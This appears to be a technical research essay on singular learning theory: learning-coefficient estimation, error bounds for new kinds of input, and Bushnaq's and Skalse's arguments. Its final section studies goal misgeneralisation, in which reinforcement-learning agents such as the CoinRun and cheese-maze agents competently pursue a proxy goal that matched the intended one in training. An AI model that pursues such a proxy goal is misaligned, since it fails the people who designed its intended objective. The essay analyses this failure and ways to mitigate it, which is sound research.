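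Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using the exponent at a chosen loss scale instead of taking the limit. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c small. The exponent is 1/4 at losses well above c⁴, where the quartic term dominates, and 1/2 at losses well below c⁴, where the quadratic term dominates. (The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c.) They do not settle how to choose the scale, but suggest that it should depend on the question. For networks trained from different random seeds, for instance, it might be the variation in loss between seeds.

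### How far away is the limit?

Vaintrob argues that the exact coefficient is usually the wrong number for real networks, because exact singularities are fragile and the limit may need more data than anyone will have. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives the example of a weight matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. The exact coefficient takes a special value when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero. In trained networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly equal to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. A singular value s becomes visible at about n = 1/s². With α = 0.5, about a hundred are visible at n = 100 and a thousand at n = 1,000, so the effective coefficient does not stay constant over any range of n.

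This objection seems right to me for that example. Watanabe and Amari's calculation doesn't resolve it, because the true distribution in it approaches one singularity at one scale.

The main example in Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is a tanh network with 128 hidden units, no biases and one Gaussian input, learning the zero function. Its output is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a basis suited to Gaussian inputs, and K is half the sum of the squared coefficients. For typical weights, the k-th squared coefficient falls off roughly like exp(−π√k), and coefficients whose squares are below 1/n hardly affect the posterior. The even coefficients are zero because tanh is odd, which leaves only the first and third above this threshold at n = 1,000. Each adds at most about a half to the effective coefficient, which is therefore at most about 1. Vaintrob predicts that the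 effective coefficient grows with the square of log n, and the results of a sampling experiment matched this prediction.

The essay compares this with an exact λ of 64, which is far too high, and concludes that the limit requires an astronomical amount of data. Kurumadani's counting rule, described earlier, allows 128 units of degree here. The first eleven odd powers use 121 of them, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the next power. The rule sets λ to half the number of powers covered, which is 5.65, and it matches the known exact values for networks with one input. By the same rough count of visible polynomials, a coefficient of 5.65 becomes possible at around a million examples. The limit may still set in later than that, but this argument no longer shows that it requires an astronomical amount of data. The effect remains, since the effective coefficient at n = 1,000 is still several times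 smaller than the exact one.

Finite-precision values can be informative even if the exact limit isn't. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a 2023 hackathon project, estimated the coefficients of networks trained to add modulo p. For networks that generalised, the estimates grew linearly with p and were within about a factor of two of the theoretical value. For networks that could only memorise a random operation, the estimates grew roughly with p², as does the amount to memorise.

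### The precision of an LLC estimate

The sampler used to estimate the LLC mostly visits parameters whose excess loss is of order 1/(nβ), so nβ sets the precision. The standard choice β = 1/log n makes this precision coarser than the posterior's by a factor of log n.

In the corridor, we can work out what an ideal sampler would find if it covered the whole prior. At n = 100,000, nβ is about 8,700, and the estimate depends on the frequency of conflicts:

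| Fraction of conflicts, ε | Ideal estimate | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Reweighting the inputs therefore raises the estimate by half, although the exact LLC never changes and the sampler makes no errors.

Practical estimates add a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards the trained weights. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the resulting value for a quadratic loss. A direction in which the loss has curvature μ contributes

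½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

This is close to 1/2 when μ is well above γ/(nβ) and close to 0 when μ is well below it. If a direction matters only on a fraction ε of the inputs, its curvature μ is multiplied by ε, so reweighting the inputs can move μ from one side of γ/(nβ) to the other.

Researchers often set the boundary high. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used β = 30/n and γ = 200 for small language models, which puts the boundary at a curvature of about 6.7. A direction that matters on only 1 per cent of inputs would need a curvature of about 670 on those inputs to reach that boundary. Because nβ is fixed at 30, adding data doesn't make the estimate more precise.

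In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) treat the inverse temperature β as a control on resolution for language models. They split the distribution of text into patterns, or modes, of decreasing strength. For a pair of words that occur only with each other, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. They prove that if a model's gradients and log-probabilities hardly respond to the weak modes, removing those modes from the data hardly changes the LLC estimate. Their bound on the change grows with β, so rarer word pairs should begin to affect the estimate as β rises.

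The theorem also limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. At the settings the paper used for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, this limit corresponds to a maximum curvature below 30. The paper reports finding no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cites a figure of about 150 for a much smaller image network. I would treat the theorem as an explanation of how estimates may behave, not as a guarantee for models with billions of parameters.

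Estimates at finite precision also depend on how the model is parameterized. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the exact LLC unchanged, but they note that it can change the volume at any fixed loss threshold.

### Why an estimate changes with the data

A change in the measured LLC could come from finite precision, but it could also occur because the new data has a different support. In that case the exact LLC may differ too, as it does in the corridor between ε = 0 and any positive ε.

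A third possibility is that the network can't match the truth exactly, so new data moves the best parameter. The earlier fit of a²x to x² − ¾x had its best parameter at a = 0 under uniform inputs, but not under the density ½ + x. An ideal estimate taken at a = 0 under the second density is about 0.2 at nβ = 100 and about −18 at nβ = 100,000. The second value is negative because the sampler reaches parameters with a lower loss than the starting point. Something similar could affect the estimates in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that use a loss comparing a model with the predictions of a separate one-layer transformer, because a model trained on ordinary text may not be at a minimum of that loss.

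Finally, the loss may have no minimum at any finite weights. A network that labels every input correctly can always lower its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, by scaling up its outputs. For example, if a single weight w gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the loss is about e^(−w), which never reaches zero. With n = 200,000, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the estimate is about −106 at w = 5 and about 0.003 at w = 15. Accuracy is perfect at both weights, but neither number is an LLC, because neither weight is a local minimum. In the modular addition project, estimates were likewise expected to become degenerate when weak regularisation allowed the weights to grow large.

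| Cause of the change | Exact LLC | Change in the estimate as nβ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Finite precision | stays the same | fades |
| New support | may differ | settles at the true difference |
| Best parameter has moved | may differ | grows in proportion to nβ |
| No finite minimum | not defined | need not settle, and depends on how long training ran |

For the bracket networks, we can rule out a change of support because Wang and Murfet changed only the frequencies of the strings. The other three causes remain possible. The labels are deterministic, so the cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights, and the weights were trained on the original mix, so they may not have been near a minimum for the new mix.

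Finite precision could explain both shifts on its own. When a classifier gives the correct label probability p, the curvature that an input adds is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Adding strings that are hard for a network therefore tends to raise its estimate, and adding easy ones tends to lower it. This fits the results for the Nested networks, whose estimates rose with the "almost nested" strings and fell with the easier "almost equal" ones.

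One could test this by replacing the true labels with the trained network's own output probabilities. Bushnaq and colleagues call the resulting measure a behavioural loss, and Ji and colleagues use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With this loss, the trained weights are an exact minimum for any mix of strings, so by the bounded-ratio argument, reweighting leaves the exact LLC unchanged. If the estimates still shifted, the cause would have to be finite precision or a sampling error. If the shift disappeared, it probably occurred because the weights weren't at a minimum of the original loss.

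Repeating the estimates at several values of nβ would then show whether the remaining shift fades. These estimates cannot distinguish an impossible input from one that is too rare to detect at the largest nβ tried, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data was generated.

The sampler also has to stay close to the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. They instead perturbed one component at a time within a region where the model's predictions hold. The bracket networks are far smaller, so it should be much easier to run a series of estimates at increasing nβ and check the predictions at each step.

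## What the coefficient says about errors on new kinds of input

The law E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n applies to fresh inputs from the training distribution q(x). Networks in use often receive inputs from a different distribution. Whether λ still limits the error on those inputs depends on whether, and how often, they could have occurred in training. We assume that the correct labels for each input stay the same.

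### Inputs that could have occurred in training

Let g(x) be the excess loss of the Bayes predictive distribution at the single input x, averaged over the labels. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative. Suppose the test inputs have a density r(x) that is at most M times the training density q(x). Then

∫ g(x) r(x) dx ≤ M ∫ g(x) q(x) dx

Averaged over training sets, the integral on the right is E[Gₙ], so the expected excess loss on the test inputs is at most about Mλ/n. If dogs make up 1 per cent of an image classifier's training distribution and the test consists only of those dogs, M is 100.

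The bound can be well above the true value. Take the corridor network with labels that follow the coin, and let the two signals conflict on 1 per cent of the training inputs. λ is 3/4, so for a test made up entirely of conflicts the bound is 75/n. To get the actual figure, recall that the expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when that example joins the data. Apart from the nSₙ term and a constant, the free energy here is

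½ log n + ¼ log(number of conflicts in the data)

Adding an example on which the signals agree raises only the first term, by 1/(2n). Adding one on which they conflict also raises the second term, by 1/(4 × 0.01n) = 25/n. The expected excess loss on a conflict is therefore about 25/n, a third of the bound. The average over both kinds of input, weighted 99 per cent and 1 per cent, is the ordinary 0.75/n.

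The frequency of conflicts cancels out when the test inputs follow the training distribution, but matters a great deal when they don't. Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues (2007) report the same effect in general in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different*. They prove an upper bound on the Bayesian error under a change of distribution, and find that lower-order terms, which one can ignore when the distribution stays the same, are important when it changes. They also propose a variant of the free energy for choosing a model to suit a particular change.

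Some test distributions lie inside the training support but have no finite M. One example is the earlier ramp, max(0, w − x), trained on inputs with density x/2 on [0,2] and tested on inputs uniform on [0,1]. K is w⁴/48, so typical posterior values of w are of order n^(−1/4). The network is wrong only where x is below w, and its error there is at most w, so the test loss is of order w³, or n^(−3/4). With 10,000 times as much data, the loss on inputs from the training distribution falls by a factor of 10,000, but the test loss falls by a factor of only 1,000.

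### Inputs outside the support

If the test inputs have zero density in the training distribution, no M exists and the argument does not apply. In the corridor with signals that always agree, the posterior mean output on the conflicting input (1, −1) stays at −1/3 for every large n. If the coin determines the right answer, that answer is −1 and half the squared error is 2/9. This error remains while the excess loss on training inputs falls to zero like 1/(2n).

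A better learner would have the same problem, because the training data are the same whether the right answer on the conflict is −1 or +1. Any number a learner outputs is at least 1 away from one of those answers, so half the squared error is at least ½ in that case. A bound computed only from the training distribution has to cover both cases, so it can't be lower than ½.

Extra assumptions about the functions can help. A polynomial of degree 10 that is correct on [−1,1] is correct everywhere, so its error at x = 2 eventually falls like 1/n. But the constant in that rate cannot be inferred from λ. For ordinary least squares with inputs uniform on [−1,1], the expected excess loss is 5.5/n on inputs from the training distribution, as λ = 11/2 implies, but about 10¹¹/n at x = 2.

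Chen and Xia (2025) show in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* that existing bounds for changed distributions become loose, and impossible to estimate from samples, when the training and test supports don't match. They propose new definitions based on entropic optimal transport, which compares two distributions by how far probability mass must move to turn one into the other, so the comparison remains meaningful when the supports differ. But any such bound still needs some information about the labels on the new inputs, because in the corridor the inputs alone don't determine whether the answer is −1 or +1.

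### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, gets an error bound for new kinds of input by dropping the input distribution. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which studies Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. This learner's total error is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data, plus any randomness in the labels. Bushnaq replaces the programs with the parameters of a neural network.

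The learner receives an input, predicts its binary label, sees the true label, updates its posterior by Bayes' rule, and moves on to the next input. The prior is uniform on a region of parameter space with volume V. Choose any parameter w\* as a reference, and any tolerance δ above zero. Let B be the set of parameters w with

|log p(y|x,w) − log p(y|x,w\*)| ≤ δ for every possible input x and both labels y

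The learner's log losses over n predictions add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the whole sequence of labels in advance:

total loss = −log [ (1/V) ∫ p(y₁|x₁,w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ,w) dw ]

The integrand is never negative, so integrating over B alone can only make the integral smaller and the total larger. Inside B, each of the n factors is at least e^(−δ) times the reference's factor. Therefore

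total loss ≤ total loss of w\* + nδ + log(V / volume of B)

The last term is a description length. In base 2, which Bushnaq uses, it is the number of times one would have to halve the prior region to reach the volume of B.

This derivation doesn't depend on how the inputs were chosen, because the parameters in B match the reference on every possible input. The inputs need not be independent, and an opponent could pick each one after seeing the learner's previous answers. In singular learning theory, by contrast, parameters only have to match the truth on average over q(x), and that average is relevant to future inputs because inputs are sampled independently from q(x).

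The reference can be any network that predicts the labels acceptably, even if it isn't the truth, and its own losses then appear in the bound. The tolerance δ can also be chosen freely. A smaller δ reduces nδ but increases the description length, so the best δ shrinks as n grows. Bushnaq also notes that ruling out some inputs may tighten the bound. If an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, the definition of B can exclude its behaviour on such images.

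The corridor example shows roughly how large the bound is. Let the network's output f be the log-odds of a binary label, and let the labels follow the coin. The reference is the coin function (a = 0, c = 1), and all four combinations of the signals are possible. Moving the parameters from (0, 1) to (a, c) changes the log-odds by at most a² + |c − 1|, so B contains every parameter for which this sum is at most δ. Those parameters fill an area of (8/3)δ^(3/2), out of a prior area of 6. The bound is smallest when δ = 1.5/n. With n = 10,000, the learner's total excess loss over the coin function is then at most 15.5 nats, or about 22 bits.

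This holds in any order, including 9,999 inputs on which the signals agree followed by one on which they conflict. The expected excess loss on that last input is about 0.05, however many agreeing inputs came before it. That loss is consistent with the bound, because 0.05 is a small part of a total of 15.5.

### The worst input and the average input

Bushnaq's volume uses a tolerance δ on the difference in log probability, whereas v(ε), the volume that defines λ, uses a tolerance ε on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two distributions never differ by more than δ in log probability, the divergence between them is at most δ²/2, because the differences across labels largely cancel when averaged.

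Now suppose the reference is a true parameter. Each member of B has an excess loss of at most δ²/2 at every input, so its average excess loss K(w) is at most δ²/2 for any input distribution. B therefore lies within the set where K(w) ≤ δ²/2, and its share of the prior is at most v(δ²/2). If the volume of B shrinks like a power of δ², with exponent λ′, then λ′ is at least λ, because matching on every input is at least as hard as matching on average. Bushnaq initially guessed that λ′ would tend to be smaller than λ, but a later version of the post corrects this.

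In the corridor, B shrinks like δ^(3/2), which is (δ²)^(3/4). λ′ is the exponent of δ², so it is 3/4, not 3/2. This equals λ for independent signals and exceeds the λ of 1/2 for signals that always agree.

The same difference in scale makes the bound looser than necessary on average. The term nδ covers the worst possible sequence of labels. If the labels follow the reference, we can use Jensen's inequality to replace nδ with nδ²/2 in a bound on the expected total. The best δ is then of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the leading term drops from 2λ′ log n to λ′ log n. For the corridor at n = 10,000, the bound falls from 15.5 to 8.2.

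The two exponents can differ even if the possible inputs are exactly the training inputs. For example, suppose the log-odds of a label are given by the ramp max(0, w − x), where x is uniform on [0,1] and the true parameter is w = 0. The average excess loss grows like w³, so λ is 1/3. The largest difference in log probability occurs at x = 0 and grows like w, so λ′ is 1/2.

Bushnaq leaves open whether the volume of B generally follows a power law, and how much larger its exponent tends to be in practice. For networks that are analytic in both inputs and weights, both answers follow from the earlier argument from generators. Suppose the possible inputs form a closed, bounded and connected region, and the training support contains an open part of it. Near a true parameter, the average excess loss and the square of the largest difference are both within constant factors of the same sum of squares,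 so the power law holds and λ′ equals λ. ReLU networks can behave differently. The single threshold unit had an exponent of 0 for inputs on [0,1], but if every input up to 3 is possible, λ′ is 1/2.

Description lengths can differ even when the exponents are equal. For polynomials of degree 10, extending the possible inputs from [−1,1] to [−1,2] divides the volume of B by about 4.8 billion, which adds 32 bits. That increase is small compared with the 10¹¹/n error at x = 2. The two figures are compatible because the bound applies to a learner that sees labels near x = 2, and a few of those labels correct it quickly.

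### Limits of a bound on the total

This reliance on labels is the most serious limitation for a network in use, which may never receive feedback on its answers. Without new labels the posterior doesn't change, and the corridor learner adds about 0.05 to its total loss with every conflict. After a thousand conflicts the total is about 50, more than three times the bound of 15.5 for a learner that keeps updating.

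Even with labels, the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. The learner may predict almost perfectly for a million inputs and then make most of its errors as soon as a new kind of input arrives. A low total therefore gives little assurance of safety if one such error could do serious harm.

The bound may also be too large to be useful. A learner that assigns probability one half to every label has a total loss of n bits on n binary labels. Even when the reference predicts perfectly, the bound improves on this only if n is greater than the description length in bits. If specifying a good solution took 10 bits for each of a million weights, the description length would be 10 million bits, and the bound would be no better than guessing for the first 10 million labels.

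Nobody has a tested way to measure the description length of a trained network. Bushnaq asks whether SGLD, the sampler used for LLC estimates, could do it. The usual version samples according to the average loss on a dataset, which can stay low even when two networks disagree greatly on an input that is rare in the dataset or missing from it. An estimator for B would also have to search for the inputs on which two networks differ most.

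The length of a description depends on the architecture. Bushnaq thinks it is generally false that a rule with a short program also has a short description in a neural network's parameters, because the bound's definition of a network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials. The claim might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited memory. Bushnaq tried to prove this but had trouble with unused weights, which tend to interfere with the computation unless they have particular values.

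### Skalse's criticism

An earlier dispute centred on how an architecture assigns volume to functions. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that a Bayesian learner's preferences among functions come from its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that turns weights into a function. The theory abstracts away from both, so Skalse thinks it can't explain why neural networks generalise.

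Skalse's example has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only training example is x = 1, y = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest coefficient, so the learner favors it over the constant function, even though the constant function looks like the more sensible guess.

The coefficients are equal. At x = 1 the output is the sum of the five terms, and its derivative with respect to θ₁ is 1 everywhere, so the sum can replace θ₁ as a coordinate, just as a² + c − 1 replaced c in the corridor. K depends only on that coordinate, so the LLC is 1/2 at all five solutions. The coefficients also stay equal when the inputs are spread over an interval. If the prior is wide enough to include the solutions, each term contributes 1/2 and λ is 5/2, whichever of the five functions is the truth. Only the multiplicity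 changes, from 7 for the constant function to 11 for x⁴, and it affects the free energy only through a log log n term.

Skalse's conclusion still holds after the correction. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on every weight, the posterior average of θ₁ is about 0.7 after many copies of the one example, because products of several numbers below 1 tend to be small. The learner does favour x⁴, but because of the prior and the parameter-function map, not the LLC.

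Daniel Murfet replied in the comments that the LLC was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic complexity, independent of the model. Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. Murfet thought the theory came close to answering this, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, which Murfet agreed the theory does not answer. Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism.

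Most of this argument was about new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Skalse was asked whether "generalisation" meant performance out of distribution, and answered that it mostly meant low test error. Skalse also thought that classical statistical learning theory had "only very limited things to say" about generalisation out of distribution, so this limitation is not specific to singular learning theory.

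One exchange in the comments concerns inputs outside the support. A commenter suggested that the loss landscape might contain all the information needed to understand how networks generalise. The person who replied, apparently Skalse, first granted that with infinite data the landscape determines the parameter-function map over the data distribution, but later withdrew even that. They were right to withdraw it, because the two versions of the plane-and-line model had the same K but favoured opposite behaviour on x₃.

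Skalse prefers to study the parameter-function map directly, and claims that for neural networks the probability of drawing a function at random falls exponentially with the function's complexity. Bushnaq's closely related description length is minus the logarithm of the probability that random weights give nearly the reference function on every possible input. If Skalse's claim holds for a given architecture at the relevant tolerances, simple rules have short descriptions in that architecture, and a learner that keeps receiving labels will make few errors on them in total, whatever the inputs are.

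## Goals that agree in training and come apart later

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by acting in an environment and collecting a numerical reward. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, the agent can earn full reward by pursuing either one. Its designers find out which goal it learned only when it meets a situation where the two lead to different actions.

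Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn the proxy goal instead of the intended one. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. An agent that merely gets stuck doesn't count. To tell these apart, they ask whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a policy that got stuck when it started from a new square had a probability of 0.07.

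### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

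An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was in random places, this agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

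When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, misgeneralisation became much rarer, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. Looking for coins only near the right-hand end would also have fit those training levels, so the data alone can't explain why the agents learned the broader rule.

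The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top-right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

"Move right" is also only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies in the same training run.

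### Regret in place of loss

CoinRun agents learn from rewards, whereas the theory described so far concerns predictions. Elliott and colleagues extend it to rewards by replacing the expected excess loss with the regret G(w), the shortfall in expected reward. The posterior becomes

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·Gₙ(w))

where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret from n recorded episodes. Other policies may have produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each one by how much more or less likely it would have been under w.

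Their theorem states that the weight of a region containing optimal parameters, before normalisation, shrinks like

n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

Here λ and m are defined as before, but with regret in place of excess loss. The local free energy formula holds with the same substitution.

The theorem requires that optimal policies almost always receive the optimal return. This rules out games of chance, in which a perfect player sometimes loses. Elliott and colleagues say that the condition holds if the environment is deterministic, but it can fail if the starting position is random. In their grid, later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.98 per step in many of the experiments. A perfect agent scores 1 if the cheese is one step away and 0.68 if it is twenty steps away, so its return varies and can't always equal the best achievable average. Comparing each episode with the best return from its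 own starting position fixes this, and it leaves the average regret unchanged because one policy can be optimal from every start.

### Cheese in the corner

The grid is 13 by 13 including its walls, which leaves 121 open cells. A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy different cells, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. As before, α is the fraction of episodes with the cheese in a random cell instead of the top-left corner. A convolutional network controls the mouse, which gets a reward when it reaches the cheese.

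Training typically passed through three policies:

- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- It still moves only up or left, but chooses its route so that it passes through the cheese if possible.
- It goes directly to the cheese.

The regret dropped sharply at each change of policy, and the LLC estimate rose. The average estimates were about 30, 126 and 328. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC estimate was a linear function of the regret and rejected that hypothesis across 25 runs (p ≈ 0.0001).

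The first two numbers are hard to interpret as exact LLCs. These policies probably aren't local minima, since the regret would fall if the mouse became slightly more likely to step towards the cheese. They may be near saddle points, where the regret falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine lists as an open problem how to choose a suitable replacement for the LLC at a saddle, even for deep linear networks.

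If we take the estimates at face value, the free energy formula gives the amount of data at which the posterior should switch from the second policy to the third. Write δλ for the difference in LLC and δG for the difference in regret. The switch comes at the n for which

n / log n = δλ / δG

δλ is about 203. Both policies are optimal when the cheese is in the corner, so δG comes only from the other episodes. When the cheese is in a random cell, the second policy reaches it only if the cheese is no lower and no further right than the mouse, which is true of 29 per cent of states. With a discount of 0.98, the missed rewards add up to δG = 0.62α.

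| Fraction of random episodes, α | Regret gap, δG | Episodes before the posterior switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 34,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 420,000 |

These figures show how the switch depends on α, but they don't predict when it will happen in real training. In one run with α of about 2/3, the mouse was still following the second policy after 2,000 updates of 9,600 episodes each, or about 19 million episodes. The timing also depends on the unit of reward. If reaching the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, every δG would be ten times as large and the switch would come more than ten times sooner.

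### When the cheese never moves

The set of optimal policies is the same for every α strictly between 0 and 1. It is larger at α = 0 because only the 120 states with the cheese in the corner can occur, so what the mouse does in the other 14,400 doesn't affect the regret.

We can calculate the effect on λ for a policy that stores separate move probabilities for every state. An optimal mouse always moves closer to the cheese, so three of its four moves are wrong if it shares a row or column with the cheese, and two are wrong otherwise. Close to an optimal policy, the regret is the sum of the probabilities of these wrong moves, up to constant factors. The probabilities can't be negative, so each one contributes 1 to λ under a uniform prior. For any position of the cheese, the mouse shares its row or column in 20 states and shares neither in 100, so there are 20 × 3 + 100 × 2 = 260 wrong moves.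 λ is therefore 260 at α = 0 and 121 × 260 = 31,460 at any positive α.

At α = 0, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" are both optimal, and both have an LLC of 260. The same is true of any policy that wanders at random only when the cheese is outside the corner, and such policies make up nearly all of the posterior. A mouse with a lookup table would stop acting competently when the cheese moved, so it wouldn't show goal misgeneralisation. An agent has to use some of the same weights in new states as in the training states to pursue a proxy goal there.

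Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as arguably a case in which learning selects a simple policy with some regret over a more complex optimal one. This explanation requires α to be positive, and more data should eventually correct the problem. At α = 0, there is no regret gap to correct it. If the two goals have different LLCs, more data shifts the posterior further towards the goal with the lower LLC, even if that goal is the proxy.

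### Training on the levels with the highest regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a more efficient way to use rare but informative levels. An adversary selects training levels on which the agent's regret is high, rather than sampling them at random. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret where the proxy and the intended goal conflict, so the adversary should select many such levels.

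In most of the experiments, the adversary selected the conflicting levels more often than random sampling would, and the agents usually learned the intended goal at values of α where random sampling failed. In a maze version of the cheese task, every method of this kind worked when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels had the cheese in a random place, and some worked with even fewer. The adversary failed to favour the conflicting levels only with one method of estimating regret in Keys and Chests, a game where the agent collects keys but gets its reward for opening chests.

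By the bounded-ratio argument, selecting some levels more often does not change the exact λ as long as no level drops out, so the benefit arises because the amount of data is finite. Raising the share of random cheese positions from 1 to 30 per cent would make the posterior switch after about 10,000 episodes instead of 420,000, according to the rough calculation above.

The adversary can't help if the level generator never produces levels where the goals conflict. If such levels first appear after training, the bound in *From SLT to AIT* applies only to an agent that keeps learning from correct labels.

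### Does training find the simplest goal?

These results suggest a general argument that, because training favours simple solutions and goal G is the simplest goal that fits the training data, the trained agent will pursue G. Langosco and colleagues give a cautious version, expecting agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that reward the agent more often.

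As explained earlier, the global λ can't rank G against a rival that differs from it only on inputs outside the training support. Their LLCs could differ and so favour one of them, but a small change to the model may reverse or remove that difference.

To see this, take the earlier corridor, where a wall signal x₁ and a coin signal x₂ always agree in training, and suppose that there are four equally common kinds of room. The coin looks the same in every room, so the network needs only one weight for it. The wall looks different in each room and needs four. In room i, the output is

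f = aᵢ²·x₁ + c²·x₂

The target is x₁, which equals x₂ in training, so

K = ⅛ [ (a₁² + c² − 1)² + … + (a₄² + c² − 1)² ]

"Go right" has c = 0 and every aᵢ = ±1. Small changes in the a's move the four terms independently, so its LLC is 4/2 = 2.

"Go to the coin" has c = ±1 and every aᵢ = 0. The average of the four brackets contributes 1/2 to the LLC. The rest of K depends on the differences between the aᵢ² and is a fourth-degree expression in four variables. The volume where this expression stays below ε is proportional to (ε^(1/4))⁴ = ε, so the expression contributes 1. The total LLC is therefore 3/2.

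The posterior favours the coin by odds that grow like √n. With a uniform prior from −2 to 2 on each weight, at n = 10,000 about 2 per cent of networks go right when the signals conflict, and at n = 1,000,000 about 0.2 per cent do. If instead the wall looked the same everywhere and the coin differed from room to room, "go right" would have this advantage.

Without the squares, the function becomes f = aᵢ·x₁ + c·x₂. The coin solution still needs only one nonzero weight, but the four terms now move independently at every solution, so every LLC is 2. The share of networks that go right on a conflict then depends on the prior. It is half if the prior is uniform from −1 to 2 for each weight, and 75 per cent if the prior limits c to the range from −1 to 1. In the squared version, the shared detector has a lower LLC because unused weights near zero barely affect the output.

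### The influence of the training procedure

The training procedure can also determine which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one training stage, while others had a second stage with a different target object. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between the objects in each of 276 pairs.

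The agents had fairly coherent preferences. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the others. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A Bayesian posterior with a fixed prior doesn't depend on the order of the same data, so neither the LLC nor the prior can account for this effect.

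In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). Both groups trained convolutional networks on images of mazes but got opposite results, so it is risky to say in advance which of two features is simpler for a network.

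A theoretical result for supervised learning also gives the optimiser a role. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD prioritises a misleading shortcut in a task where the real rule is an exclusive-or. The proof follows the network's weights through successive phases of training instead of comparing the volumes around finished solutions.

Other definitions of simplicity have a related problem. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* gives evidence that, for functions of a few binary inputs, several kinds of network, including some transformers, learn the solution with the least weight on high-degree terms. If x₂ is always 1 in training, for example, they would learn x₁ rather than the product x₁x₂. But this rule doesn't predict whether a network will learn to pursue the wall or the coin, because x₁ and x₂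 both have degree one.

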